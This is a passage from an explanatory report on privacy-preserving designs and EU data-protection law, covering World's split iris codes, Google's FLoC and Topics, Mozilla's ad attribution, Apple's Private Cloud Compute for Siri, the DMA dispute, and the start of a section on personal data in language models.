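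The draft would also limit how far World can rely on contracts to show that its data are anonymous. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Contracts can support technical measures but not replace them, and a controller should consider how reliable, verifiable and enforceable they are.

Under the draft, whether data are personal for a processor, which handles them on a controller's behalf, depends on whether the controller can identify people from them. Without this rule, a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing its processing. In one of the EDPB's examples, an online retailer that can identify its customers sends their records to an agency for analysis, so the records are personal data for the agency too. In another, a hospital sends a research institute patient records that do not identify anyone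 by themselves. The institute decides for itself why and how to use them, so the EDPB judges the data from the institute's own perspective.

The law may also change. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed adding an Article 25a on pseudonymised data to the GDPR. The European Parliament would also have to agree, so World's claim still depends on the existing text.

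### How World's system fares under the draft

A court could apply these tests to World differently than this analysis does. Under the simplified approach, World's claim of anonymity fails because anybody with all the shares could rebuild the iris codes, and each code is unique to one person. They could also link a code to one from another iris-recognition system, or infer that a particular person had registered with World.

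The contextual approach is more favourable to World's claim, at least when the data are in an outsider's hands. A thief who steals one university's shares has only random numbers. If the thief has no realistic way to get a second set, the stolen data meet all three criteria.

The university's position depends more on its legal role than on its distance from World. If it runs the comparisons on World's instructions, it is a processor, and the shares are personal data for it whenever they are personal data for World. To be in the research institute's position, it would have to decide for itself why and how to use the shares. That is hard to imagine, because the computation works only if all the parties run the same protocol for the same purpose, and World sets that purpose. A university that helped choose the purpose could become a joint controller, even though it cannot read the codes.

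World's own perspective therefore matters most. Suppose the shares are held securely and World can never read a code. When a registered user returns to an Orb, the computation still shows that this person has registered before, and World turns them away. World has distinguished this person from people who have not registered and treated the two differently. The EDPB regards a person as indirectly identifiable if a company can identify them using methods that other parties control. On this reading, the shares are personal data for World even if nobody ever merges them.

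World could reply that it learns very little. It gets a yes or no about an unnamed person who chose to be scanned, and with the newer protocol it need not find out which record matched. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that World can look up a particular customer. It also exposes a gap in BayLDA's reasoning. Under the EDPB's draft, the purpose of processing helps to show that data *relate* to a person, but whether that person is *identifiable* is a separate question. The purpose of the shares may be to recognise people, but that alone does not make anybody identifiable. However, World's system also provides the means of identification every time it recognises somebody.

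How much anyone could learn also depends on which scans the system accepts. If it accepted iris codes from any source, World or a government could check whether a particular person had registered by submitting a code made from a photograph. BayLDA thought that ordinary images of sufficient quality would be enough. World disputes this, saying that its codes require the Orb's infrared cameras and a private algorithm. Accepting only fresh scans signed by an Orb would reduce the risk in either case, and an authority could check whether the system enforces this restriction.

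Will's remarks are hard to reconcile with his authority's decision. He suggested that reliably separating the shares would be enough to make them anonymous, but the decision treats them as personal data even if nobody can combine them. The EDPB's draft guidelines support the decision more than they support his remarks, although they do not bind the Bavarian court.

World would have a stronger case if it argued that splitting the codes satisfies the duty of security. The newer design protects users when a thief, a dishonest employee or a government order reaches only one holder's share, the kind of protection BayLDA found missing in 2023. BayLDA also accepts that pseudonymisation can support data minimisation. But even if these arguments succeeded, World would still have to obtain explicit consent and erase data on request.

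Even if World fully established that the shares are anonymous, it would still need users' consent at the Orb, because scanning an eye, computing the code and splitting it all involve processing biometric data. But World could then keep the shares even if a user later withdrew consent and asked for erasure.

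## Advertising profiles computed inside the browser

World's system cannot read the iris codes it has split, but it still distinguishes registered people from unregistered ones. Online advertising sorts people into much finer groups based on what they might buy, and ad companies usually do this by tracking them across sites. Google tried to replace this tracking with profiles computed inside the user's browser, so that advertisers would learn a person's interests without receiving their browsing history.

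Ad companies usually track people across websites with *third-party cookies*. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. An ad company with content on both a news site and a shoe shop's site can store an identification number when someone visits the news site and read it again when they visit the shop's. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) cites a 2018 estimate that many such companies could see at least 91% of an average user's browsing history. In 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting these cookies, and it proposed a system called FLoC to replace them in advertising.

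### FLoC: groups with similar browsing histories

FLoC stands for Federated Learning of Cohorts, although the version Google tested used no federated learning. The browser took the list of domains its user had visited in the past seven days and turned it into a string of 0s and 1s, using an algorithm that tends to give similar lists similar strings. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each domain has a fixed row of +1s and −1s. The browser adds up the rows for the visited domains, position by position, and writes 1 where the total is positive and 0 where it is negative.

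| Domain visited | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cycling shop | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Recipe site | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Code | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the user had visited a weather site with the row −1, −1, +1 instead of the recipe site, the code would be 101, which still matches the original in two of three places.

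A central server then grouped browsers whose codes started the same way into *cohorts* of at least 2,000. The server needed the codes for this but not the browsing histories. Any website could ask a browser for its cohort number. In 2021, Google tested the system on millions of Chrome users outside the EU, whom it enrolled automatically. The test produced 33,872 cohorts. Google blocked the 2.3% of cohorts whose members visited sites on a sensitive subject, such as health, much more often than other people did.

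Although a cohort number shared with 2,000 others does not identify anyone, it can change as the user's browsing changes, so a tracker that records it every week soon has a sequence that few other people share. Berke and Calacci tested this on a year of browsing data from about 94,000 American computers, split into 305,312 four-week samples. Cohorts of at least 2,000 gave them about 100 cohorts each week, which allows a million sequences over three weeks and 100 million over four. More than half of the samples had a unique sequence after three weeks, and 95% did after four.

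A tracker could use such a sequence much like a cookie, provided it saw the same browser on both sites week after week. Berke and Calacci measured how distinctive the sequences were, not how often a real tracker could use them. However, if the minimum cohort size stays the same, FLoC becomes less private as it gains users, because more users create more cohorts and therefore more possible sequences. At the scale of Google's trial, there were over a billion possible two-week sequences.

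They also looked for the leak of race and income that critics had predicted, and did not find it. People of different races and incomes visited noticeably different sites, but the cohorts did not concentrate any of these groups more than chance would. Google cancelled FLoC in early 2022 with little explanation.

### Topics: a few interests, sometimes a false one

Its replacement, Topics, told websites much less:

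1. A classifier in the browser assigned each site the user visited to subjects from a public list, such as "Fishing". The list eventually had 469 topics and left out sensitive ones such as ethnicity.
2. At the end of each week, the browser picked the user's five main topics.
3. When an ad company asked, the browser gave it up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks. It chose each at random from that week's five, and different sites could get different answers.
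4. In 5% of cases, the browser substituted a topic drawn at random from the whole list.

The random topics did little to help users deny a particular interest, although that was their purpose. If one user in 100 has fishing among their five topics, a site sees "Fishing" from such a user about 19% of the time (0.95 / 5) and from anybody else about 0.01% of the time (0.05 / 469). An advertiser that sees "Fishing" can therefore be about 95% sure the interest is real. Users had better protection against tracking across sites, because a news site and a shop often received different topics for the same person.

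Researchers measured that protection by simulating a tracker that collects topics on two sites and tries to match the visitors. *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023) modelled a population from real browsing records and found that the tracker could eventually match 15% to 17% of 1,000 users correctly. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) used the browsing histories of 1,207 real people and found a rate of 2% after one week of observation and 4% after three. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time in both studies. Topics therefore made tracking much harder than cookies do, but didn't prevent it. The match rate should fall as the number of users grows, because the list of topics doesn't grow with it.

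The 2% and 4% figures were corrected after a Google engineer pointed out a bug in the first simulation, which he could do because the code was public. Outsiders cannot check Google's own study, *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023), in the same way because it used a proprietary set of Chrome histories.

Google never removed the cookies that Topics was supposed to replace. In April 2025 it also dropped a planned prompt asking users whether to keep them, according to *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, a case page from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. On 17 October 2025 Google retired Topics and most of the related technologies, citing "low levels of adoption", according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*. Advertisers had little reason to switch to Topics while cookies, which gave them more precise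 information, were still available.

### Mozilla's attribution system and the noyb complaints

Advertisers also want to know whether their ads work. In July 2024, Mozilla added a feature called *privacy-preserving attribution* to its Firefox browser to measure this without tracking individuals.

Suppose a shoe shop advertises on three websites. Ana sees the ad on the second one, and Firefox stores a record of this on her computer. When she later buys shoes from the shop, it asks Firefox for a report. Firefox writes the report as (0, 1, 0), with one number for each website, and splits it into two random-looking shares, much as World splits an iris code. Mozilla gets one share and a partner organisation gets the other. Each organisation adds up the shares it receives from many browsers, and the two combine only their totals, with random noise added. The shop might learn that the second website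 led to about 310 sales, but not that Ana's purchase was one of them.

The Austrian campaign group noyb complained to its national data-protection authority in September 2024. Its main objection was that Mozilla had switched the feature on in a software update without asking users. noyb argued that the browser, rather than websites, now tracked users, though it conceded in EDRi's *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024) that this might be an improvement on more invasive cookies. Mozilla called the feature a "non-invasive alternative to cross-site tracking", according to TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature*, and said it was running a limited test.

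In June 2024 noyb had made a similar complaint about Chrome. It argued that Google's prompt presented Topics as a privacy feature, so people who accepted it didn't realise they were agreeing to advertising based on their browsing. The Austrian authority does not appear to have published a decision on either complaint.

### Why computing on the device can require consent

Both complaints concern consent, which the GDPR does not always require. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate law, is stricter about users' devices. Under its Article 5(3), anyone who stores information on a person's phone or computer, or gains access to information already stored there, needs that person's consent. The only exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for providing a service the user has explicitly requested. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

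Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive refers to "information", not "personal data". The EDPB (2024) explains in the final version of its *Guidelines 2/2023* that the provision aims to protect the device as part of the user's private sphere. A company that proves its data are anonymous would therefore fall outside the GDPR but still be subject to Article 5(3).

The Guidelines expressly cover local processing. If software computes a result on the device and then makes it available to somebody else, for instance through a browser function that websites can call, the recipient gains access to stored information, even though the device produced that information itself. When the EDPB published the draft in 2023, its chair, Anu Talus, said the aim was to stop companies from circumventing the consent rule, according to EFDPO's *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy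 Directive*.

On this reading, an ad company that asks Chrome for a topic needs the user's consent, just as it would to read a cookie. A company reading FLoC's cohort numbers would have needed it too. Mozilla could argue that nobody gains access to Ana's report, since each recipient sees only random numbers, but noyb could answer that information still leaves her computer. The rule may even cover the updates phones send to train Gboard. If it does, an opt-out would not be enough, because valid consent requires users to actively agree.

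Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* warns that the EDPB's broad interpretation of Article 5(3) may have unintended consequences. One is that a company has to ask for the same consent whether it reads a permanent identification number or receives one noisy total from a million browsers, so Article 5(3) gives it no legal advantage for choosing the more private design.

### Hiding the data without limiting the power

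The re-identification studies all examine whether someone could identify a user. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, has argued for years that this focus is too narrow. In 2020 he applied the argument to the contact-tracing software that Apple and Google built into phones, which kept people's contacts confidential but left the two companies in control of what the phones could compute. In his view, a company that controls the software on millions of devices can sort and influence people without holding their data.

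A lender could advertise expensive loans to people whose browsers have classed them as interested in gambling. A perfect version of Topics would prevent the lender from learning their names, but they would still see the ads. Berke and Calacci mention price discrimination, predatory marketing and targeted disinformation as possible results of such grouping, and none of these requires identifying the person affected.

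The design also gives the maker of the browser more power. Google wrote the list of topics, decided which subjects were too sensitive, and set the rules for access, while also running one of the largest advertising businesses. This is partly a matter for competition law, which is why the CMA was involved. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) likewise treats privacy as one aim among several, and finds that much of the market's innovation is also out of line with EU goals on user safety and fairness.

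In GDPR terms, the critics' point is mostly about purpose limitation. A browser keeps a history so that its user can find a page again. Using that history to select ads is a new purpose, even if the history never leaves the computer. Google would still have to justify that purpose and let people object to it.

The designers reply that simply blocking cookies would be worse. Advertising pays for much of the free web, and ad companies that lose cookies may turn to covert methods such as *fingerprinting*, which recognises a device by its settings. Google also let users see and delete their topics, which they can't easily do with a profile on an ad company's server. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled third-party cookies for some users, and revenue from those users fell by an average of 52% at the 500 largest publishers. That probably overstates the loss from abolishing cookies altogether,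 because advertisers could shift their spending to users who still had them.

This reply depends on the comparison with cookies. Chrome kept its cookies, so Topics gave advertisers an additional source of information and did not replace the more intrusive one. Firefox already stopped trackers from using cookies to link visits to different sites, so Mozilla's system created a new flow of data about its users, however well protected. But the critics' argument is weaker against Mozilla in another respect, because its system counts sales and does not choose who sees which ad. It therefore gives nobody a profile they could use to target a gambler.

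### The exceptions that EU governments propose

In October 2026 the Council drew a similar line between measuring ads and targeting people. Its position on the Digital Omnibus would keep the consent rule in Article 5(3) but allow six exceptions, for processing "solely related to and strictly necessary for" a listed purpose, as Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, reports. Besides transmission, requested services and technical security, the list contains three kinds of measurement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises the conditions:

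- **A site's own audience:** the results must be anonymous and aggregated. The provider or its contractor may not share the data, combine them with data from elsewhere or use them for anything else.
- **Media audiences:** the data must be pseudonymised, and the measurement may not follow people beyond the service.
- **Contextual advertising,** which matches ads to the page on display: the measurement may not involve profiling or data from other sites. It may not use data from earlier visits either.

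Selecting ads by topic is not on the list, so a revived Topics would still need consent. Mozilla's system would probably need it too, because it connects an ad on one website with a purchase on another. A newspaper could count its readers on an ordinary server without their consent if it met the conditions on sharing and reuse. The proposal would thus exempt the newspaper's system, which relies largely on its operator's promises, but probably not Mozilla's, whose operators are technically unable to read the individual reports. The exemption depends on the purpose and on whether data cross from one site to another.

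The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) proposes that audience measurement without consent should use no persistent identifiers or fingerprinting, with short retention and an explicit ban on reuse. The UK may instead relax its rules on advertising. According to Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, the ICO has advised the government on seven exemptions for advertising, which cover ad delivery, contextual targeting, billing and fraud prevention.

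The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council only after that. Under the Council's text, member states would have another 24 months to write the exceptions into national law.

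## Apple's Siri and cloud computers their operator is meant not to read

The largest language models don't fit on a phone. The one behind Apple's new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 600 gigabytes of memory, dozens of times what a phone has. The phone therefore has to send difficult requests to a data centre.

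A cloud server must decrypt a request before the model can answer it, so the end-to-end encryption that protects private messages won't work here. Apple's alternative, introduced in 2024, is Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple's staff cannot read the data the servers process. Apple's design document, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how an ordinary cloud service can fall short on privacy despite good intentions. A software update may accidentally start logging requests, an engineer repairing a server may copy personal data, and users can't tell which software a server is running.

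### One request from phone to server

Suppose Ana asks Siri to find the last message from her clinic and draft an email telling her employer when she will be away.

1. If the phone's own, smaller model can do the job, nothing leaves the phone. Otherwise, the phone writes a request containing the prompt, the name of the model it wants and some settings. The prompt has to include whatever the model needs to know, in this case the clinic's message.
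2. The phone asks for available servers and gets back a small selection. It does so through a relay run by another company, which hides its internet address from Apple, and it gives no name or account.
3. Each server proves which software it is running. The phone rejects any server that fails this check.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can open it. The machines that pass it along do not have the key.
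5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes Ana's data.

Apple still has to keep out people who aren't entitled to use the service, so it uses a *blind signature*, which lets it sign a ticket without seeing the ticket's number. In an example with small numbers, each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, an exponent only Apple knows. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

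Ana's phone picks the ticket number 17 and disguises it with a random number, 2. It computes 17 × 2³ = 136, which wraps around to 4, and sends Apple the 4. Apple signs it by computing 4⁷, which wraps around to 16. The phone divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 8, which is Apple's signature on 17. When the phone later submits 17 and 8 with a request, Apple can confirm that 8³ wraps around to 17. But Apple saw only 4 and 16 when it signed, so it cannot tell whose ticket this is. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long.

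### What attestation and the public log prove

The servers' proof in step 3 is called *remote attestation*. When a server starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the server's software. This fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single instruction. The chip then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the server's public encryption key, using a signing key that never leaves the chip.

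Ana's phone checks that the signature comes from Apple-certified hardware and that the fingerprint appears in a public log. It then encrypts the request with the public key named in the statement. The statement has to include that key because an attacker could otherwise forward a genuine server's proof and substitute their own key.

The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the log. It pays for reports of serious flaws and provides a simulated server that runs on a Mac.

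Together, attestation and the log prove that only servers running a publicly listed version of the software can open Ana's request. If Apple secretly built a version that copied her requests, her phone would not use it unless Apple listed it, which would leave permanent evidence.

They do not prove that the listed software is harmless. Somebody has to examine it, and Apple publishes most of it as machine code, with readable source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, so a harmful version could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. The log works mainly as a deterrent, because Apple could not hide afterwards what it had run.

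### Why the data should not persist

Apple removed the tools administrators normally use to inspect a running server, including remote login and general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave the machine. The program that runs the model deletes each request after processing it, and the server regularly clears the program's memory in case anything remains.

As a further safeguard, the server encrypts its storage with a random key that it creates at each restart and never saves. Restarting the server therefore makes everything it had stored unreadable, including data that a bug in the deletion program left behind. Until the restart, this safeguard does not protect that data.

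Apple also designed the system to prevent an attacker who takes over a few servers from choosing whose data they get. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and a phone encrypts each request for 50 of them. An attacker who controls one server could open 0.5% of requests. To have an even chance of opening a given request from a particular user, the attacker would need about 140 servers, because the system that selects the 50 receives no information identifying that user.

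Ana's risk grows with use, however. If she sends 200 requests, the chance that the attacker's single server could open at least one is 63%. The attacker would not know in advance that it was hers, but an email to her employer probably contains her name.

### Siri moves to Google's data centres

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran entirely on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced a new generation of models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. The most demanding requests now go to servers in Google Cloud with Nvidia graphics processors, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. Less demanding ones stay on the phone or go to Apple's own servers.

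Apple used to control the chips, the software and the buildings, but now it controls only the software. The new servers rely on *confidential computing*, the industry's term for trusted execution environments that cloud customers can rent. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server, and Nvidia's extends this protection to the graphics processor. Google supplies a security chip called Titan.

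Apple has added several protections of its own:

- A public, append-only ledger lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system, to make it harder to slip in a doctored machine.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on security chips from at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one is not enough.
- The encryption keys are kept in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

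Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, regardless of who owns the data centre. Google Cloud adds that the two companies developed open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

The new system did not have all these protections from the start. In June, Apple wrote that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so preview testers had to rely more on Apple's promises than the finished design would require.

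Google and Meta have built similar systems. The table compares all three as their makers first presented them.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Early uses | Siri and writing tools | Suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones | Summaries of unread WhatsApp messages |
| Protected hardware | Apple chips, and since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | Google's own AI chips and AMD processors | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors |
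| Relay that hides the user's internet address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main outside check | Public log and published software | Review by a security firm | Log of software fingerprints held by another company, and reviews by security firms |

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, but a member who asks for a summary sends everybody's messages to a Meta server. Members can turn on a setting that blocks this. Ana's clinic has no such setting for when she asks Siri about its message.

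### What users still have to trust

Ana's phone does all the checks on the servers, and Apple writes the phone's software. If that software sent a second copy of her request elsewhere, the log would not show it, although researchers can inspect iPhones too. She also has to trust that the relay company doesn't help Apple work out who sent a request, and that somebody competent reads the published code.

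The hardware is a more serious concern. In 2025, several academic teams attacked protected Intel and AMD servers by inserting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. These processors encrypt what they write to memory, but on the affected models the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so an attacker could work out secrets by watching for repetitions. In some cases these included the key that signs the server's attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one.

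One of these attacks, TEE.fail, worked against Intel's TDX, the technology Apple adopted the following year. It could also undermine Nvidia's protection, which relies on the processor's attestation. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to prevent. This is a large exception for privacy by architecture, because the company that runs a data centre has physical access to every machine in it.

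Apple's hardware ledger may help against part of this threat. If phones accept only machines on the ledger, a key extracted from an unlisted Intel server is useless. The ledger would not stop an attacker who could open up a listed server, but that attack is harder to exploit because only Apple can choose the software, and it would need Google's help to tamper with the machines, which Google holds.

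*Side-channel attacks* infer secrets from traces such as how long a computation takes or how much data the server sends, and may need no physical access. Google found such a leak in its keyboard system, through the length of encrypted messages. Apple says it designs all the software on the server to resist these attacks and does not rely on confidential computing alone.

None of this research shows that anyone has read Siri requests, but it does show that "cannot read" means "cannot read without a costly and probably illegal attack on the hardware". The GDPR's duty of security allows for some remaining risk, so the attacks do not make the design unlawful. But a controller must keep its assessment up to date, and one written before 2025 would understate what an insider could do with a circuit board.

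### Storage and purpose

No European data-protection authority appears to have published a decision on Private Cloud Compute, so its compliance has to be judged from the GDPR and from rulings on other systems.

Apple has a strong case on storage limitation, because its servers delete Ana's request once they have answered it and no longer need it. In its opinion on airports, the EDPB gave little weight to a 48-hour storage period because the operator could change it. Apple could also change its deletion rule, but it would have to list the new software in a public log before any phone would use it. An authority can therefore check what would otherwise be an internal retention policy. This argument covers only the servers. Siri now has an app for finding past conversations, so a record of them exists somewhere, and Apple has to justify separately how long it keeps any copy.

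Apple can make almost as good a case for purpose limitation. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the claim that the servers use data only to answer the request and then retain nothing. Its *PCC* (2024) points out that this can be true only if the servers run finished models and do not train on the requests, because training leaves traces of the data in the model. Apple describes the system as one for running models, and says that Google cannot train on the requests either.

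Apple's restriction is looser than the one in Google's keyboard system, where each upload carries a fixed list of permitted programs. An iPhone accepts any version of the server software that Apple has approved and logged, so Apple could add a purpose by publishing an update. But the new software could use only future requests, because the servers don't keep old ones.

### How much the request contains

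Data minimisation is harder to assess. Private Cloud Compute removes most of what identifies the sender, such as her account and internet address, but it does not limit what she or her phone puts in the prompt. A request to draft one email can include a diagnosis, an employer's name and the text of someone else's message.

Siri might be able to write Ana's email from the clinic's last message alone, but it might write a slightly better one if it also had her calendar, the rest of the correspondence and her earlier emails to her employer. As with film recommendations, more data nearly always helps a little. Attestation can show that a server deleted all the data, but not that the phone needed to send it. To check that, an authority would have to examine how the phone selects what to include, which happens before any of the server's protections apply.

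The authority could also ask why a request has to leave the phone. In the airport cases, the EDPB rejected central databases because storing templates on phones would achieve a similar result. By the same reasoning, Apple would struggle to justify sending a kitchen-timer command to a data centre. The phone is not a realistic alternative for work that needs a model of 1.2 trillion parameters. For requests between these extremes, Apple would need test results showing how much worse the phone's own model performs.

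### A controller that cannot see the data

Joint controllers do not all need access to the personal data, the Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* in 2018. A German education company ran a Facebook page and received anonymous statistics about its visitors. Facebook collected the underlying data through cookies, and the company never saw them. The Court still held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, because it had set up the page and chosen criteria for the statistics. The ruling is relevant to Apple, which might make a related argument that it isn't responsible for data it cannot read.

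The EDPB likewise accepts in its draft guidelines on anonymisation that a party can be a controller without access to the data. Apple makes the decisions that define a controller, such as what Private Cloud Compute is for, which models it offers, what the servers may record and when they delete it. These decisions also make the architecture private, so Apple's role as controller becomes clearer as its control over the system improves.

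*Wirtschaftsakademie* does not completely settle the matter, because Facebook could see the data even though the education company couldn't, whereas in Apple's system only the user is supposed to see them. The GDPR's exemption for personal use may cover Ana, but it does not cover Apple, which provides the means of processing. Apple could at most argue that it does so as a processor rather than a controller, but that is difficult because it controls so many of the essential choices.

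Apple could also argue that the requests are anonymous to it. The Court's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* helps that argument because it recognises that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. However, Apple's servers process the text of Ana's email, including her name, and return a result made for her. Apple's best evidence that it can't identify anyone is that its staff can't read the text, and the research on hardware attacks helps show how far that is true.

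Google houses the machines but does not decide what they do with Siri requests, so it is most likely a processor. It would then need a contract with Apple that meets the GDPR's requirements, even though the architecture is supposed to make most of the promises in such a contract unnecessary.

### When a company cannot find a person's data

To answer a request for access or erasure, a controller has to find the right person's data, which is difficult if the design hides identities.

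*When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) uses an earlier version of Siri as one example of this conflict. At that time, Apple stored voice recordings under a random identifier instead of the user's name or account. It kept them in this form for six months, and could keep a copy without the identifier for up to two more years. Apple maintained that it could not retrieve a particular person's recordings because it had no link between the identifier and the person.

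Yet the recordings were not anonymous. People say their own names to Siri, mention their families and ask for directions home, and a voice can itself identify a speaker. A determined intruder who stole the recordings could have identified many of the speakers. The design left users exposed to this risk while preventing them from seeing or deleting their recordings.

Article 11 of the GDPR suspends the rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and portability if a controller's purposes don't require it to identify people and it can demonstrate that it is unable to identify the person making a request. These rights apply again if the person provides additional information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object.

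Siri users could not easily provide that information. The phone held the random identifier, but Apple gave users no way to look it up and use it in a request. Apple's inability to find the recordings was partly a result of how it had built the system. Article 11 is unclear on whether a controller may rely on an obstacle that it could easily have avoided. There is a good argument that it may not, since Article 25 requires controllers to build *all* the data-protection principles into their systems and to protect people's rights.

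Veale and his co-authors recommended building parallel systems for people to exercise their rights, and explaining the trade-off in impact assessments and privacy notices. Apple later moved in this direction when, in 2019, it stopped keeping audio recordings by default and added a button that deletes Siri history from its servers. The phone can send the random identifier with the deletion request, so Apple does not need to know whose history it is. The conflict was therefore avoidable for erasure, at least while the identifier was still attached.

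Private Cloud Compute largely removes the conflict because, after a few seconds, its servers hold no data for Ana to see or erase. She can still find out what her phone sent through a report Apple added to the iPhone's privacy settings, which exports a list of recent requests from the phone itself. The person who wrote the message in her prompt has no such report and will probably never know that the servers processed the message.

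Some systems cannot delete everything because they have to keep data about people. World has to keep its iris codes in some form, and an assistant that learns a user's habits over months has to store them somewhere. The designers of such systems have to provide for access and erasure from the start, for example by storing the only key that can locate a user's record on the user's device.

### The dispute over Siri in the EU

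Most Europeans cannot yet use the new Siri on their phones because of competition law, not the GDPR. Apple presented the assistant as Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that it would leave it out of that year's iPhone and iPad software in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on very large platforms, known as *gatekeepers*.

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. This duty covers the iPhone and iPad systems, but not the Mac or the Vision Pro headset. EU users can have Siri AI on the latter two, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, so Apple evidently did not see the GDPR as an obstacle to offering the assistant in Europe.

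Apple objected that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give rival assistants the same deep access that Siri has to messages, purchases, files and actions in other apps, without the safeguards Apple considers essential (Quartz, 2026). Private Cloud Compute protects what Siri sends to the cloud, but a competitor could send Ana's clinic message to ordinary servers and keep it.

In November 2025, Apple proposed the *Trusted System Agent*, a layer of software between the data on the phone and competing assistants. It would give the assistants the information they needed without allowing them unrestricted access. Apple had not built it and wanted the regulators' approval before starting, according to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*. It also wanted 18 months to phase the system in. The Commission rejected the plan.

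Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple complained regulators had rejected every proposal it made over several months. The European Commission responds in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that "nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". It says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply and instead asked for an exemption of more than 18 months, which the law does not allow and which could have strengthened Apple's position in a new market. Euronews (2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

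These accounts are compatible on the main facts. Apple offered a design for software that did not exist, and asked to launch Siri ahead of its rivals while building that software. Neither side has published the details needed to tell whether this was a serious proposal or a request for a head start. The Commission's competition department refused a request for the Commission's correspondence with Apple and its minutes on the Trusted System Agent, according to the request page *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*.

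Apple's concern is legitimate in principle. The DMA lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system through measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. A layer that passes on only the data a task requires could qualify, and would also serve data minimisation. The European Commission points out that rivals would need the user's consent to get access, but Ana's consent does not protect the other people whose messages are on her phone.

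The difficulty with Apple's proposal is that Apple would decide what a rival assistant "needs". If Siri could read a whole conversation while other assistants got a summary, the layer would protect Apple's market position as well as privacy. An impartial solution would apply the same limits to Siri, or give any assistant full access if its servers passed checks as strict as those for Private Cloud Compute. The Commission evidently thinks access for rivals is workable, since in April 2026 it proposed measures to let competing assistants on Android send emails and order food through a user's apps.

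Relations have improved since June. Around the end of that month, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held "constructive" talks with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*). In October, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought the best case was a further delay of about five months (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

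In early November, Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and Apple has not announced a launch date. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) cites a journalist at an Apple event who reported that the outlook was better than the company's public statements suggested. The article speculates that the launch could come in spring 2027.

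## Large language models and whether their parameters contain personal data

Private Cloud Compute protects what Ana types, but not the people whose data trained the model that answers her. Developers train large language models on web text that mentions many people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. If a model's parameters contain personal data, anyone who keeps a copy needs a legal basis for storing it and may have to answer erasure requests. If they don't, the GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the answers, but not the model itself.

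### Two views of what a model stores

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that language models store no personal data. The paper bases this argument on how models process text. Software splits the text into tokens, so a name such as "Mia Keller" might become "M", "ia", "Kell" and "er". Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next token. The finished file contains a list of tokens and these numbers, but no sentences about Mia Keller.

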